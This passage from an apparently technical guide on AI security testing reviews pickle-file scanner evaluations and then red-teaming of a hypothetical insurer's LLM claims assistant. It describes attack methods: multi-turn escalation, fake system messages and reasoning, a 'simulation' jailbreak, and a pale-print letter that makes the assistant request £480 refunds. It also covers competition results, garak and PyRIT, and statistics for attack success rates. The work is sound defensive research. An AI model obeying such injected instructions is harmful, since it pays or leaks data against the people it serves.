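The result also depends on the LLM that DITTO uses to judge the shortened record of each file. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. The three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, produced 20 false alarms. In seven of those cases, the LLM's reasoning described a harmless model but its final verdict was "likely malicious". DITTO took 4.2 seconds per model on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for each of the other scanners.

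In an earlier part of the same study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. The 706 models weren't a random sample, since Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had marked the other 21 "unsafe".

Ohayon and colleagues also tested their own scanner, SafePickle. It calculates the proportion of each instruction type in a file, ignoring function names. A classifier trained on labelled files then uses these proportions to judge whether the file looks malicious. On the team's own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, the best version had an F1 of 90.0%, compared with 62.8% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners.

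SafePickle's 90.0% isn't comparable with Fickling's score. The 90.0% matches an average of two F1 scores, one for finding malicious files and one for finding harmless files, and a high score is easier to get on the second because most of the files are harmless. Fickling's score covers malicious files only. SafePickle's score for malicious files is about 82%, which is still the best but by a smaller margin.

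The developers also trained SafePickle on their own files and tested it on PickleBall's collection. They conclude that SafePickle consistently outperforms all existing scanners, but the F1 they report for this test is 81.2%, which is better than PickleBall's 76.1% and worse than PickleScan's 86.8%. The 81.2% is also hard to reproduce, because SafePickle caught 93% of the 82 malicious files and passed 60.8% of the 255 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of about 59%. It did better on files that other scanners struggle with, catching all nine that the developers built to defeat scanners and all five in a small set of working malware.

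### Files made to get past scanners

Other researchers test scanners by attacking them. Liu and colleagues used their analysis tool, PickleCloak, to find 133 functions that attackers could misuse. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of these functions. Seven of their nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error worked against all four scanners.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) later retested 57 of the PickleCloak files. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, although Liu and colleagues had reported their findings to the makers of both scanners.

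ShadowPickle then made 3,000 malicious files of its own by adding harmful commands to popular text-generation models and compared them with 3,000 harmless models. The comparison also included PyTorch's restricted loader and ModelTracer.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged, of 3,000 | Harmless files stopped or flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
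| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling's F1 score here is 0.68, compared with 0.67 for a scanner that flags every file. Fickling didn't flag 166 of the harmless files, and Pradhan and colleagues counted all 166 as correct verdicts, even though Fickling had crashed on 24 of them.

The attacks behind the zeros for PickleScan and ModelScan all require the victim to first install an extra package or download an extra file. Two of the three types also require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. Pradhan and colleagues consider these conditions realistic because model publishers often ask users to install packages. But they found only 31 lists of required packages in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, so such requests seem fairly rare among popular models of this kind.

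How much the condition matters depends on the package. One type of attack uses a package that replaces part of Python. An attacker who can persuade someone to install such a package can usually run code from it directly and hardly needs the model file. Another type uses an ordinary package that can run commands. This is more worrying, because someone could check the package, find nothing wrong and install it. If the insurer's servers accepted only packages on an approved list, most of these attacks would fail whatever the scanner reported.

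The team also uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, where PickleScan marked two of the three types "suspicious", so the zero in the table may depend partly on how the team treated that label. That result is also for PickleScan 0.0.32, which was an old version when the results appeared in July 2026. The test is good evidence that scanners can miss functions they don't recognise, but it doesn't measure how many of these files would harm a typical user.

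### Why the same scanner gets different scores

The published false-positive rates for the three older scanners are hard to reconcile:

| Test | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Not tested | 0% | 100% |
| Qin and colleagues, all harmless models | 28.7% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |
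| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall's files | 7.5% | 100% | 42.9% |

PickleScan's 0% is a result of how Pradhan and colleagues chose their harmless files. They used popular models and left out any that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Those scanners include PickleScan, so it was bound to do well.

Two teams tested the same commit of ModelScan (the same exact version of the code) and got conflicting results. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file in both of their collections, while Pradhan and colleagues report that it flagged no files, malicious or harmless. The teams tested different files, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of them misread the scanner's output. Checking a few of the scanner's reports by hand before publishing a rate of exactly 0% or 100% can help catch such errors.

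Recall varies just as much. Pradhan and colleagues tested scanners on 85 malicious files that an earlier study had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. The commands in those files mostly relied on a well-known Python function that most scanners forbid.

### Ten malicious files in ten thousand

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, ten of which are malicious, and its scanner catches all ten. PickleScan's false-positive rate of 25.1% on the 706 models would produce about 2,507 false alarms among the 9,990 harmless files. DITTO's rate of 0.7% would produce about 70.

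Only 0.4% of the first scanner's alarms are real, compared with 12.5% of the second's. If an engineer spends an hour on each alarm, as the hypothetical insurer's engineer did with the fraud classifier, the first scanner's alarms take more than a year of work to check and the second's take about two weeks.

Published precision figures are higher than a scanner would achieve in real use, because malicious files are far more common in the tests. They made up about 9% of DITTO's test files and half of ShadowPickle's. DITTO's precision was about 93% in that test, but the same error rates would give 12.5% if one file in a thousand were malicious. If only one in 100,000 were malicious, a company using it would have to investigate about 700 false alarms for every real attack.

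These numbers matter more to a model hub than to the insurer. If the insurer loads 12 new models a year, a rate of 25.1% means about three false alarms a year, which is a tolerable amount of work. The insurer should worry more about malicious files that its scanner passes or can't read.

### Harmful file or risky function?

Testers have to decide what a scanner should flag before they can count its errors. Lan and colleagues distinguish files that do something malicious from files that only contain a function an attacker could misuse, and they count a flag as correct only for the first kind. Every false alarm from ModelAudit and Fickling was for a harmless file that used custom code to rebuild an object. An organisation that bans such code would consider those alarms correct.

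The 21 models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" show the same disagreement. Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of the image model YOLO that use `getattr` to find one of their own parts. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling flagged all 21, which is accurate as a warning about a risky function but a false positive if taken as a report of an attack.

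Test sets can also label harmless files as malicious. Qin and colleagues found that one of the 84 files used as malicious samples to test PickleBall was harmless, after inspecting it and running it in isolation. PickleBall's perfect score on malicious files therefore counted blocking this harmless file as a success.

Demonstration files are harder to classify. The 24 models that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1-nano were obvious demonstrations of an attack. Such a file might run a command that only prints a message. Qin and colleagues count them as malicious because the same method could run any command, but someone looking for files that cause damage might disagree.

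### Synthetic files, real files and near-copies

With synthetic files, testers know exactly what each file does and can include attacks that nobody has yet seen in use. Lan and colleagues used only synthetic files, so they could be sure of their labels, but their results don't show how often the scanners would fail on a real hub. Collections of real malicious files, such as PickleBall's, have a different bias because they consist almost entirely of files that scanners have already caught.

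The number of files can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. For each type of attack, Pradhan and colleagues put 20 harmful commands into 1,000 models. A scanner that compares only function names would be tested on about 22 different names across all 3,000 files, so its score of zero is closer to 22 failures than to 3,000.

Qin and colleagues built seven files to test loading routes, all containing the same command in different wrappers. The files test whether a scanner can open a file in seven ways, but they test whether it recognises a dangerous function only once. Near-copies among harmless files matter too, because a scanner that flags `getattr` will flag one YOLO model after another for the same reason.

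Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty even when they contain no copies. ModelScan flagged all 22 malicious families that it judged in the eBay test. If those were a random sample, its true miss rate could be as high as 12.7%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for DITTO's 92 successes gives an upper limit of 3.2%. Neither set was random, so these limits are probably too optimistic, especially against an attacker who studies the scanner first.

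### The minimum a scanner evaluation should publish

Lan and colleagues published the scanner versions, file hashes, raw output and reviewed verdict for all 510 scans, so others can check their arithmetic. Ohayon and colleagues released their data but not their code, which is proprietary. A useful evaluation should include at least:

- **Versions and settings.** The exact version of each scanner, the time limit, and how the testers treated "suspicious" verdicts, crashes and failed scans.
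- **Raw counts.** How many malicious and how many harmless files the scanner flagged, passed and failed to judge. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from these six numbers.
- **The source of the files and labels.** Who collected and labelled the files, and whether any of the tested scanners helped to choose them.
- **The definition of malicious.** Whether a risky function is enough, and what a victim would have to install or switch off before the file could do harm.
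- **Distinct cases.** How many different attacks and model families the files represent.
- **A trivial comparison.** What a program that flags every file would score on the same set.
- **False alarms in realistic use.** The number to expect if, say, one file in a thousand is malicious.
- **Who built what.** Whether the scanner's developers also assembled the test, and how the scanner performs on files they had never seen.

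The insurer can obtain some of these figures for its own models in an afternoon by scanning the ones it has already reviewed and approved. Those models should all be harmless, so the insurer can use them to measure the false-positive rate and decision rate, but not recall.

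## Attacking the LLM application

Once the hypothetical insurer has approved its model files, the testers can attack the claims assistant that runs on them. Most first attempts fail, and much of the skill is in noticing which ones nearly worked.

### The working loop

Suppose the tester wants a reply that contains a marked fact from another invented customer's file. She begins by hand, in a test window connected to the LLM and its system prompt, with a few invented letters pasted in. She gives a neighbour's claim number and asks for the details, and the LLM refuses. She then poses as the neighbour's daughter, helping her father with his paperwork. The LLM refuses again, but its reply reveals that the claim is still open, so this near miss is worth more of her time than a flat refusal.

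She then changes one thing at a time, such as the family relationship, the reason for asking or the language, so she can tell which change helps. When one version gets the LLM to name the neighbour's street, she writes a script that sends 200 variations of it overnight. Three replies contain the marked fact.

She still has to repeat those three attacks on the staging copy, which has the filters, the retrieval system and the tools. The message filter blocks two, but the third works because the retrieval system fetches letters for any claim number in the conversation without checking whose claim it is. She would not have found that fault in the test window, where she pasted in the letters herself.

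The tester logs failed attacks as carefully as successful ones, because both are needed to calculate a success rate. Each entry includes the full text that the LLM received, its reply, any tool calls with their arguments, the state of the ledger afterwards, the verdict, and the versions of the model, system prompt and filters.

### How the main attacks work

Developers train an LLM to refuse partly by showing it examples of requests it should refuse. Rephrasing makes a request less like those examples while keeping its meaning. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) mentions putting the request in the past tense and splitting it into pieces, two methods that people discovered. Role play supplies a setting, such as a film script, in which the forbidden answer is a natural continuation.

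Other attacks escalate over many turns. The LLM's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so each small concession can make the next one more likely. A customer might ask the claims assistant what a goodwill payment is, then how large one would be in a case like hers, and then ask for the money. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of these messages.

A program produces optimised text by repeatedly making small changes to a string and keeping those that make the desired reply more likely. The most direct methods need the model's internal calculations, which an attacker can get for the insurer's LLM because its weights are public. People rarely find such strings by hand, but the strings often look like gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text may catch them.

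Since the LLM receives retrieved data and instructions as one text, attackers often disguise hidden instructions as a system message, a user's message or the LLM's own reasoning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%, but most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off. The rate could be higher or lower against a model with it switched on.

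An attacker can also misuse a tool without making the LLM do anything unusual. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. Marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, so a list of banned actions wouldn't prevent the attack. The tester has to check whether the user wanted that message marked.

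Private data can leak from the model's training data, from the system prompt or from whatever the application fetches during a conversation. At the insurer the letters matter most because they may contain bank details and medical history. The LLM can't reveal a letter it never had, so the most reliable protection is to keep other people's letters out of the text it receives.

Harmful output can also cause harm in another program. Suppose the claims assistant writes summaries for clerks, and a claimant's letter contains a piece of web code. If the LLM copies the code into the summary and the clerk's page renders the summary as HTML, the code runs in the clerk's browser. The LLM may have summarised the letter faithfully, but the page is at fault because it should display the summary as plain text.

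### From a planted letter to an attempted refund

In the insurer's first threat model, a claimant with a genuine claim for a broken window posts a letter about it. He adds a paragraph in pale print telling the assistant that he has overpaid and should receive £480.

The testers' first letters fail because the print is too pale for the scanning software to read. They switch to a slightly darker shade, which the software can read but a claims handler still overlooks when she glances at the page. The next few attempts also fail because the assistant mentions the paragraph and asks the customer what it means. After a day of rewording, one version produces a refund. The testers then run 149 variations through the staging copy, and six refunds of £480 appear in the test ledger.

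A success rate of 4% is twice what the claimant needs to make a profit. It is also well above the director of claims' 1% limit, so the refund tool stays off for now. The testers then trace the attack and ask what should have stopped it at each step.

| Step | Safeguard that should have stopped the attack | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| The post room scans the letter | Software that flags print a person can barely see | No such software; the paragraph became ordinary text |
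| The application stores the text | The filter for suspicious instructions | It checks customers' messages but not letters |
| The retrieval system selects the letter | A search limited to the customer's own claims | Missing, and it wouldn't have helped because the claim is his own |
| The application joins the letter to everything else | Labels that mark the letter as data, with a rule never to follow instructions inside them | Present, but the LLM sometimes ignored the rule |
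| The LLM asks for a refund of £480 | The rule to refund only overpayments | The LLM followed it in 143 of 149 attempts |
| The application passes the request to the payment system | A comparison with the payment records | The application checked only that the sum was below £500 |
| The payment system pays | An alert about unusual refunds | It would have sounded only after ten refunds in an hour |

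The most serious fault is that the application doesn't compare the request with the payment records. The insurer's rule about overpayments exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, which the LLM may not follow. A few lines of ordinary code could look up the claim and reject the request. The wording of the claimant's letter couldn't affect this check, because the code doesn't process the letter. Filters are a weaker safeguard because the claimant can keep rewording his letter to get past them, but the insurer should still extend its existing filter to letters.

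The insurer adds the comparison and the testers run all 149 variations again. This time the LLM issues seven refund requests, and the application rejects them all. Someone who tested only the LLM would correctly report that it was still vulnerable, but the claimant gets no money. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend defences outside the model, including designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

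An application can also fail even when its LLM resists an attack. Suppose the claims assistant shows the retrieved letters in a panel beside each reply. A customer enters her neighbour's claim number, and the retrieval system fetches his letters. The LLM refuses to discuss them, but the panel still shows them to her. A tester who judged only the reply would wrongly record a pass.

### People, scripted tools and attacking models

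| | Good at finding | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Near misses, and faults that depend on how the business works | Skilled staff time | Failures that appear once in hundreds of attempts; optimised strings |
| Scripted tools | Known attacks, and old faults that return after an update | Setting up the first run | Attacks that nobody has added to the script |
| Attacking models | Variations on an idea, and long conversations | Running two or three models, and checking the verdicts | Attacks the model refuses to write; damage that doesn't appear in a reply |

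*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that 69.5% of automated attempts at a set of challenges succeeded, compared with 47.6% of manual ones. Automation helped most where the attacker had to search systematically, while people did better on some creative tasks. Successful manual attempts were often faster, by a factor of 5.2 in median cases. Only 5.2% of the users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled or more determined than the rest, so automation probably doesn't explain the whole gap in success rates.

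Human and automated red teaming are generally difficult to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners, whose failures lower the human average. The number of attempts before the first success isn't a fair comparison either, because automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the best attacking models perform about as well as experienced human red teamers, but automated methods don't naturally come up with some of the strategies people have found.

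**garak** is a free command-line tool for testing LLMs. A tester chooses a target and a set of probes. Each probe sends one kind of prompt, such as encoded instructions or known jailbreaks, and detectors then evaluate the replies. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.15.0, released by June 2026, which records every attempt in one log and the successful attacks in another. garak sends each prompt ten times by default, which is too few to detect rare failures reliably, so the insurer should raise that number for the attacks it cares about.

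A standard garak run would check whether the claims assistant can write malware or repeat slurs, but not whether it pays £480 to the wrong person. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate from unrelated probes can mislead, and give the example of a banking chatbot, which needs probes about banking. The insurer can write its own probes, but someone who knows how claims work has to supply the ideas.

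**PyRIT**, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, gives testers more components to combine: a set of prompts, converters that translate or encode them, a connection to the target, a strategy for choosing the next message and a scorer that judges the reply. The current release in early December 2026 was 1.2.1. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the toolkit now includes a command-line scanner and a browser interface, and can test complete applications as well as models.

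Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) found that PyRIT was good at running and logging conversations but evaluated only text, so it could detect an agent's claim to have called a tool but could not verify the call. The assessment also found that beginners struggled with the toolkit and that experts still had to set the strategy and interpret the results. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July, so some of these criticisms may be out of date. The insurer can test the most important criticism, about tool calls, by having the staging copy issue a refund and checking whether PyRIT's log shows the payment or only the reply.

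Both tools can also use one LLM to attack another. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* describes a system in which a general-purpose LLM holds an ordinary-looking conversation with the target. At each turn it uses the target's last reply to choose among seven kinds of attack and write the next message. In garak's version, the attacking model records its reasoning where the target can't see it.

Another garak probe, `agent_breaker`, attacks agents through their tools. It takes a list of the tools or asks the agent for one, looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts per tool by default. Each attempt starts a new conversation and draws on the earlier failures. Another model judges the agent's replies. At the insurer, checking the ledger would be more reliable, because the model could count a refund that the assistant only claimed to have made, or miss one that the reply didn't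 mention.

The Cloud Security Alliance notes that many established models refuse to write attacks, so testers spend time finding one that will. garak's documentation recommends using different models as the attacker, the target and the judge, because using one model for several roles may lead to missed successes.

In its PyRIT announcement, Microsoft (2024) said its red team used automation to do routine tasks and to find areas that needed more attention. The insurer's testers can likewise run garak against the bare LLM on the first afternoon, test refunds and privacy by hand, and use an attacking model to produce variations of attacks that nearly worked.

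### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran a public competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Contestants attacked agents that had simulated tools and tried to make them break a stated rule, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up competition that tested only indirect prompt injection.

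| | 2025 competition | Successor, published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In a 2025 competition, contestants broke every model on every type of behaviour they attempted. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so the insurer is right to worry about its letters. But a session can include many attempts, and only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. The overall rate in the successor competition was similar, at 3.2%, but the two competitions differed too much to show whether models had improved.

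In the successor competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, contestants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants showed little sign of running out of ideas.

These rates don't transfer directly to a real application. Contestants could see the conversation before the agent read their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas the insurer's claimant would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and the published figures imply about 2% for Opus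 4.5. These higher rates are more relevant to the insurer, because a wrongful refund costs the same whether or not the reply mentions it.

Many attacks carried over from one model to another. After the 2025 competition, the organisers replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when each was attempted once, and most approached 100% when each was attempted ten times. One short template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

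Attacks that succeeded against the strongest models were the most likely to work on others. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks and found that the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Some of the overlap may be because contestants adapted attacks they already knew worked elsewhere, but that wouldn't explain why attacks on the strong models transferred so much more often.

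This matters when a tester picks attacks to reuse. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues chose to publish had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. They are a reasonable first test for the insurer's open-weight LLM, but a company with a stronger model would learn very little from passing all 95.

Individual skill also mattered. The most widely effective attack in the successor competition told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. One contestant wrote all 63 near-copies of this attack, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Prize money came to less than $5 per success in both competitions, excluding the organisers' costs and the contestants' unpaid hours. An organisation with a small budget might get more from a few days' work by one very good attacker than from a larger team of average skill.

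Both studies found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so the insurer can't assume a more capable LLM will ignore the planted letter. It has to repeat the test after any upgrade.

Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bug bounty in which contestants attack agent software already in use. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but is also a sponsor. A company should learn more about its own risk from attacks on finished products than from attacks on simulated tools, if the organisers publish the failures as well as the successes.

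### How a test can go wrong

The application may change between testing and launch. At the insurer, a developer shortens the system prompt two days before launch and deletes the sentence telling the LLM to treat letters as data, so all the test results are for the old prompt. The testers should record a hash of the prompt and settings at the start, compare it with a hash of the live version at the end, and repeat the most serious attacks if the two differ. With a rented LLM, they also need to ask whether the supplier can change the model without changing its name.

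Undeclared settings cause similar trouble. A tester may have good reason to switch off the message filter, for example to find out how the LLM copes without it. If she doesn't report this, the insurer's managers will read 40 successful attacks as 40 faults in the live assistant. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a filter that exists only on the staging copy makes the assistant look safer than it is. Less obvious settings, such as reasoning mode, matter too. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, 35% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning off and 30% with it on. They stated which models had run without reasoning, so readers can allow for the difference.

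Tools in a staging copy can sometimes affect real accounts and customers. If someone builds the copy by duplicating the live system and leaves a working payment key in it, an automated attack could make hundreds of real payments overnight. The test assistant might also send confirmation letters to real customers. Before the first attack, the insurer's testers request a one-penny refund for an invented customer and check that it appears only in the test ledger. They run a similar check on every tool that can send, delete or pay, and they use keys that work only on the staging copy.

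The work can also harm the testers. The claims assistant's replies are mostly dull, but to test whether it wrongly turns away a family after a fire, a tester has to write as a distressed parent, perhaps thirty times in an afternoon, and read every reply. Testers of general-purpose models may have to get the model to describe abuse or suicide, and writing those requests could be harder on them than only reading the replies.

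Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away. This works only if testers, including contractors, can hand over an attack goal without giving a reason or losing pay. The insurer limits this part of the work to two hours a day per person and pairs each tester with a colleague who can take over. It also has an LLM sort the replies first, so people read only a sample and the cases it marks as doubtful. This reduces the exposure but can't remove it, because the doubtful cases may be the most upsetting and somebody still has to check the LLM's classifications.

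## From attack attempts to a success rate

The hypothetical insurer's testers have measured how often one attack, the planted letter, reaches one goal. For privacy, they want a rate that covers many goals. They write 200 goals, each of which is to make the assistant reveal a health detail from a different invented customer's file. They try each goal once and get 18 disclosures, a success rate of 9%.

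Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack reaches a goal drawn from a stated population, under stated conditions and by a stated definition of success. They compare it to the survival rate in a drug trial, which matters because of what it implies for future patients. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be misleading, and they argue that comparisons of ASRs often make this kind of mistake.

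They set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The underlying probabilities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately measure its own probability (measurement validity). A narrow error bar guarantees neither, because it reflects only sampling error. The insurer should therefore decide before testing starts how it will measure the ASR.

### Define success, then sample the goals

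The insurer counts an attempt as successful if the reply states or confirms a health detail that is in another customer's file. A reply that invents an illness doesn't count, because it discloses nothing. Answering "yes" when a customer guesses that her neighbour has diabetes does count if the diabetes is in his file.

StrongREJECT, a 2024 test with its own automated judge, addressed a similar problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that StrongREJECT's developers showed many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning the model didn't refuse but its reply was of little use to an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if the instructions it gives wouldn't work. Both rules are defensible, but success rates measured under different rules aren't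 comparable.

The goals also have to represent real harms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier evaluation, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were about political activities. They judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier evaluation had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that rate is poor evidence that either model was unsafe.

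The insurer draws its 200 goals at random from a list that matches its real mix of claims, so the 9% estimates the risk to a typical file. If the testers had chosen the files that looked easiest to extract, the figure would describe only those files. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing rates between types of harm unless the goals are equally difficult. A higher rate for privacy than for refunds might only mean that the testers wrote easier privacy goals.

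### Decide how many attempts each goal gets

If each of *K* independent attempts at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. This chance grows quickly with *K*, so comparing success rates without accounting for *K* can be meaningless.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B Chat, which compared a new method with GCG. The new method varies the settings that control how the LLM picks its words, while GCG optimises a string of characters to add to the request. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for GCG. But the new method had 392 tries per goal, with eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising reply. GCG got one reply per goal, after 500 steps of optimisation. A goal with a 1% chance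 of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the number of tries alone might explain the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that gives GCG 392 tries too, using the strings it built along the way.

In a partial rerun of the study on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. At higher temperatures, the chance of success per try fell for many goals but rose from almost zero to a small value for others. Small chances add up over many tries, so a 5% chance per try becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49.

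In another experiment they sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak. They drew 50 replies to each request at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier evaluation had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests also weren't harmful. The result is still a good reason to compare any new attack with plain repetition, using the same number of tries for both.

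When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on an agent, the average success rate also rose, from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

The insurer can't tell from one try per goal what ten tries would achieve, because that depends on how the chance of success varies between goals:

| Chance of success per try | Goals reached in one try | Goals reached in ten tries |
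|---|---|---|
| 9% for every goal | 9% | 61% |
| 60% for 30 goals, zero for the other 170 | 9% | 15% |
| 100% for 18 goals, zero for the other 182 | 9% | 9% |

The testers therefore have to repeat the attempts, and the threat model should determine how many they make. If the chat window locks an account after five suspicious messages, the relevant figure is the success rate for five tries. If a claimant can send 30 letters, it is the rate for 30.

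Testers can also use the logs to calculate success rates for fewer attempts. Suppose they made 20 attempts at one goal and two succeeded. The chance that five attempts picked at random from those 20 include at least one success is 1 − C(18, 5)/C(20, 5), or 45%, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Averaging this chance over all the goals gives the ASR for five attempts.

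### Predicting the effect of more attempts

An attacker can sometimes make far more attempts than the testers can. Estimating *p* for each goal from the test and putting it into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* usually understates the attacker's success rate, because a goal that was never achieved in 100 test attempts gets an estimated *p* of zero. If its true chance is 0.5% per attempt, an attacker will almost certainly achieve it within 1,000 attempts.

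*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that an attempt's chance of success varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. With many attempts, the share of goals not yet achieved then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of attempts and α is estimated from the test. If 60% of goals have not been achieved after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% should remain after 1,000.

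One study used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the obvious approach. The study also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters and capitals had a lower success rate on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained model, but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

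Such predictions may not work for every attack. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the success rate of their random alterations rose along a power-law curve, which they used to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the Beta model to a combined attack and reports a poor fit, because the attack achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and many others not once in 100 attempts. Where possible, the insurer should make as many attempts as its attacker could, and label any estimate for more attempts than it made as a forecast.

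### Judge the replies

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a share *a* of the replies are real successes. The judge correctly counts TPR × *a* of all replies and wrongly counts FPR × (1 − *a*), so on average:

observed rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

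Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks on each system truly succeed half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system's replies, the measured success rate will be 46%. If it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the other's, the measured rate will be 60%. The judge labels 80% of replies correctly in both cases, so its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

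Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an LLM judge gave 64% and 36%.

Gao compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. The people judged 45% of the replies harmful. The rates below are calculated from Gao's published precision and recall.

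| Judge | Success rate it would report | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 53% | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 1% |

The last three are small general-purpose models that Gao used with a short, untuned prompt. A larger model or a better prompt would probably miss fewer successes, but a tester who used one of these three without checking it could report a 3% success rate where people would report 45%.

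Other recent results range from very good to useless:

- In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 replies. In all five disagreements it had counted a harmless reply as a success.
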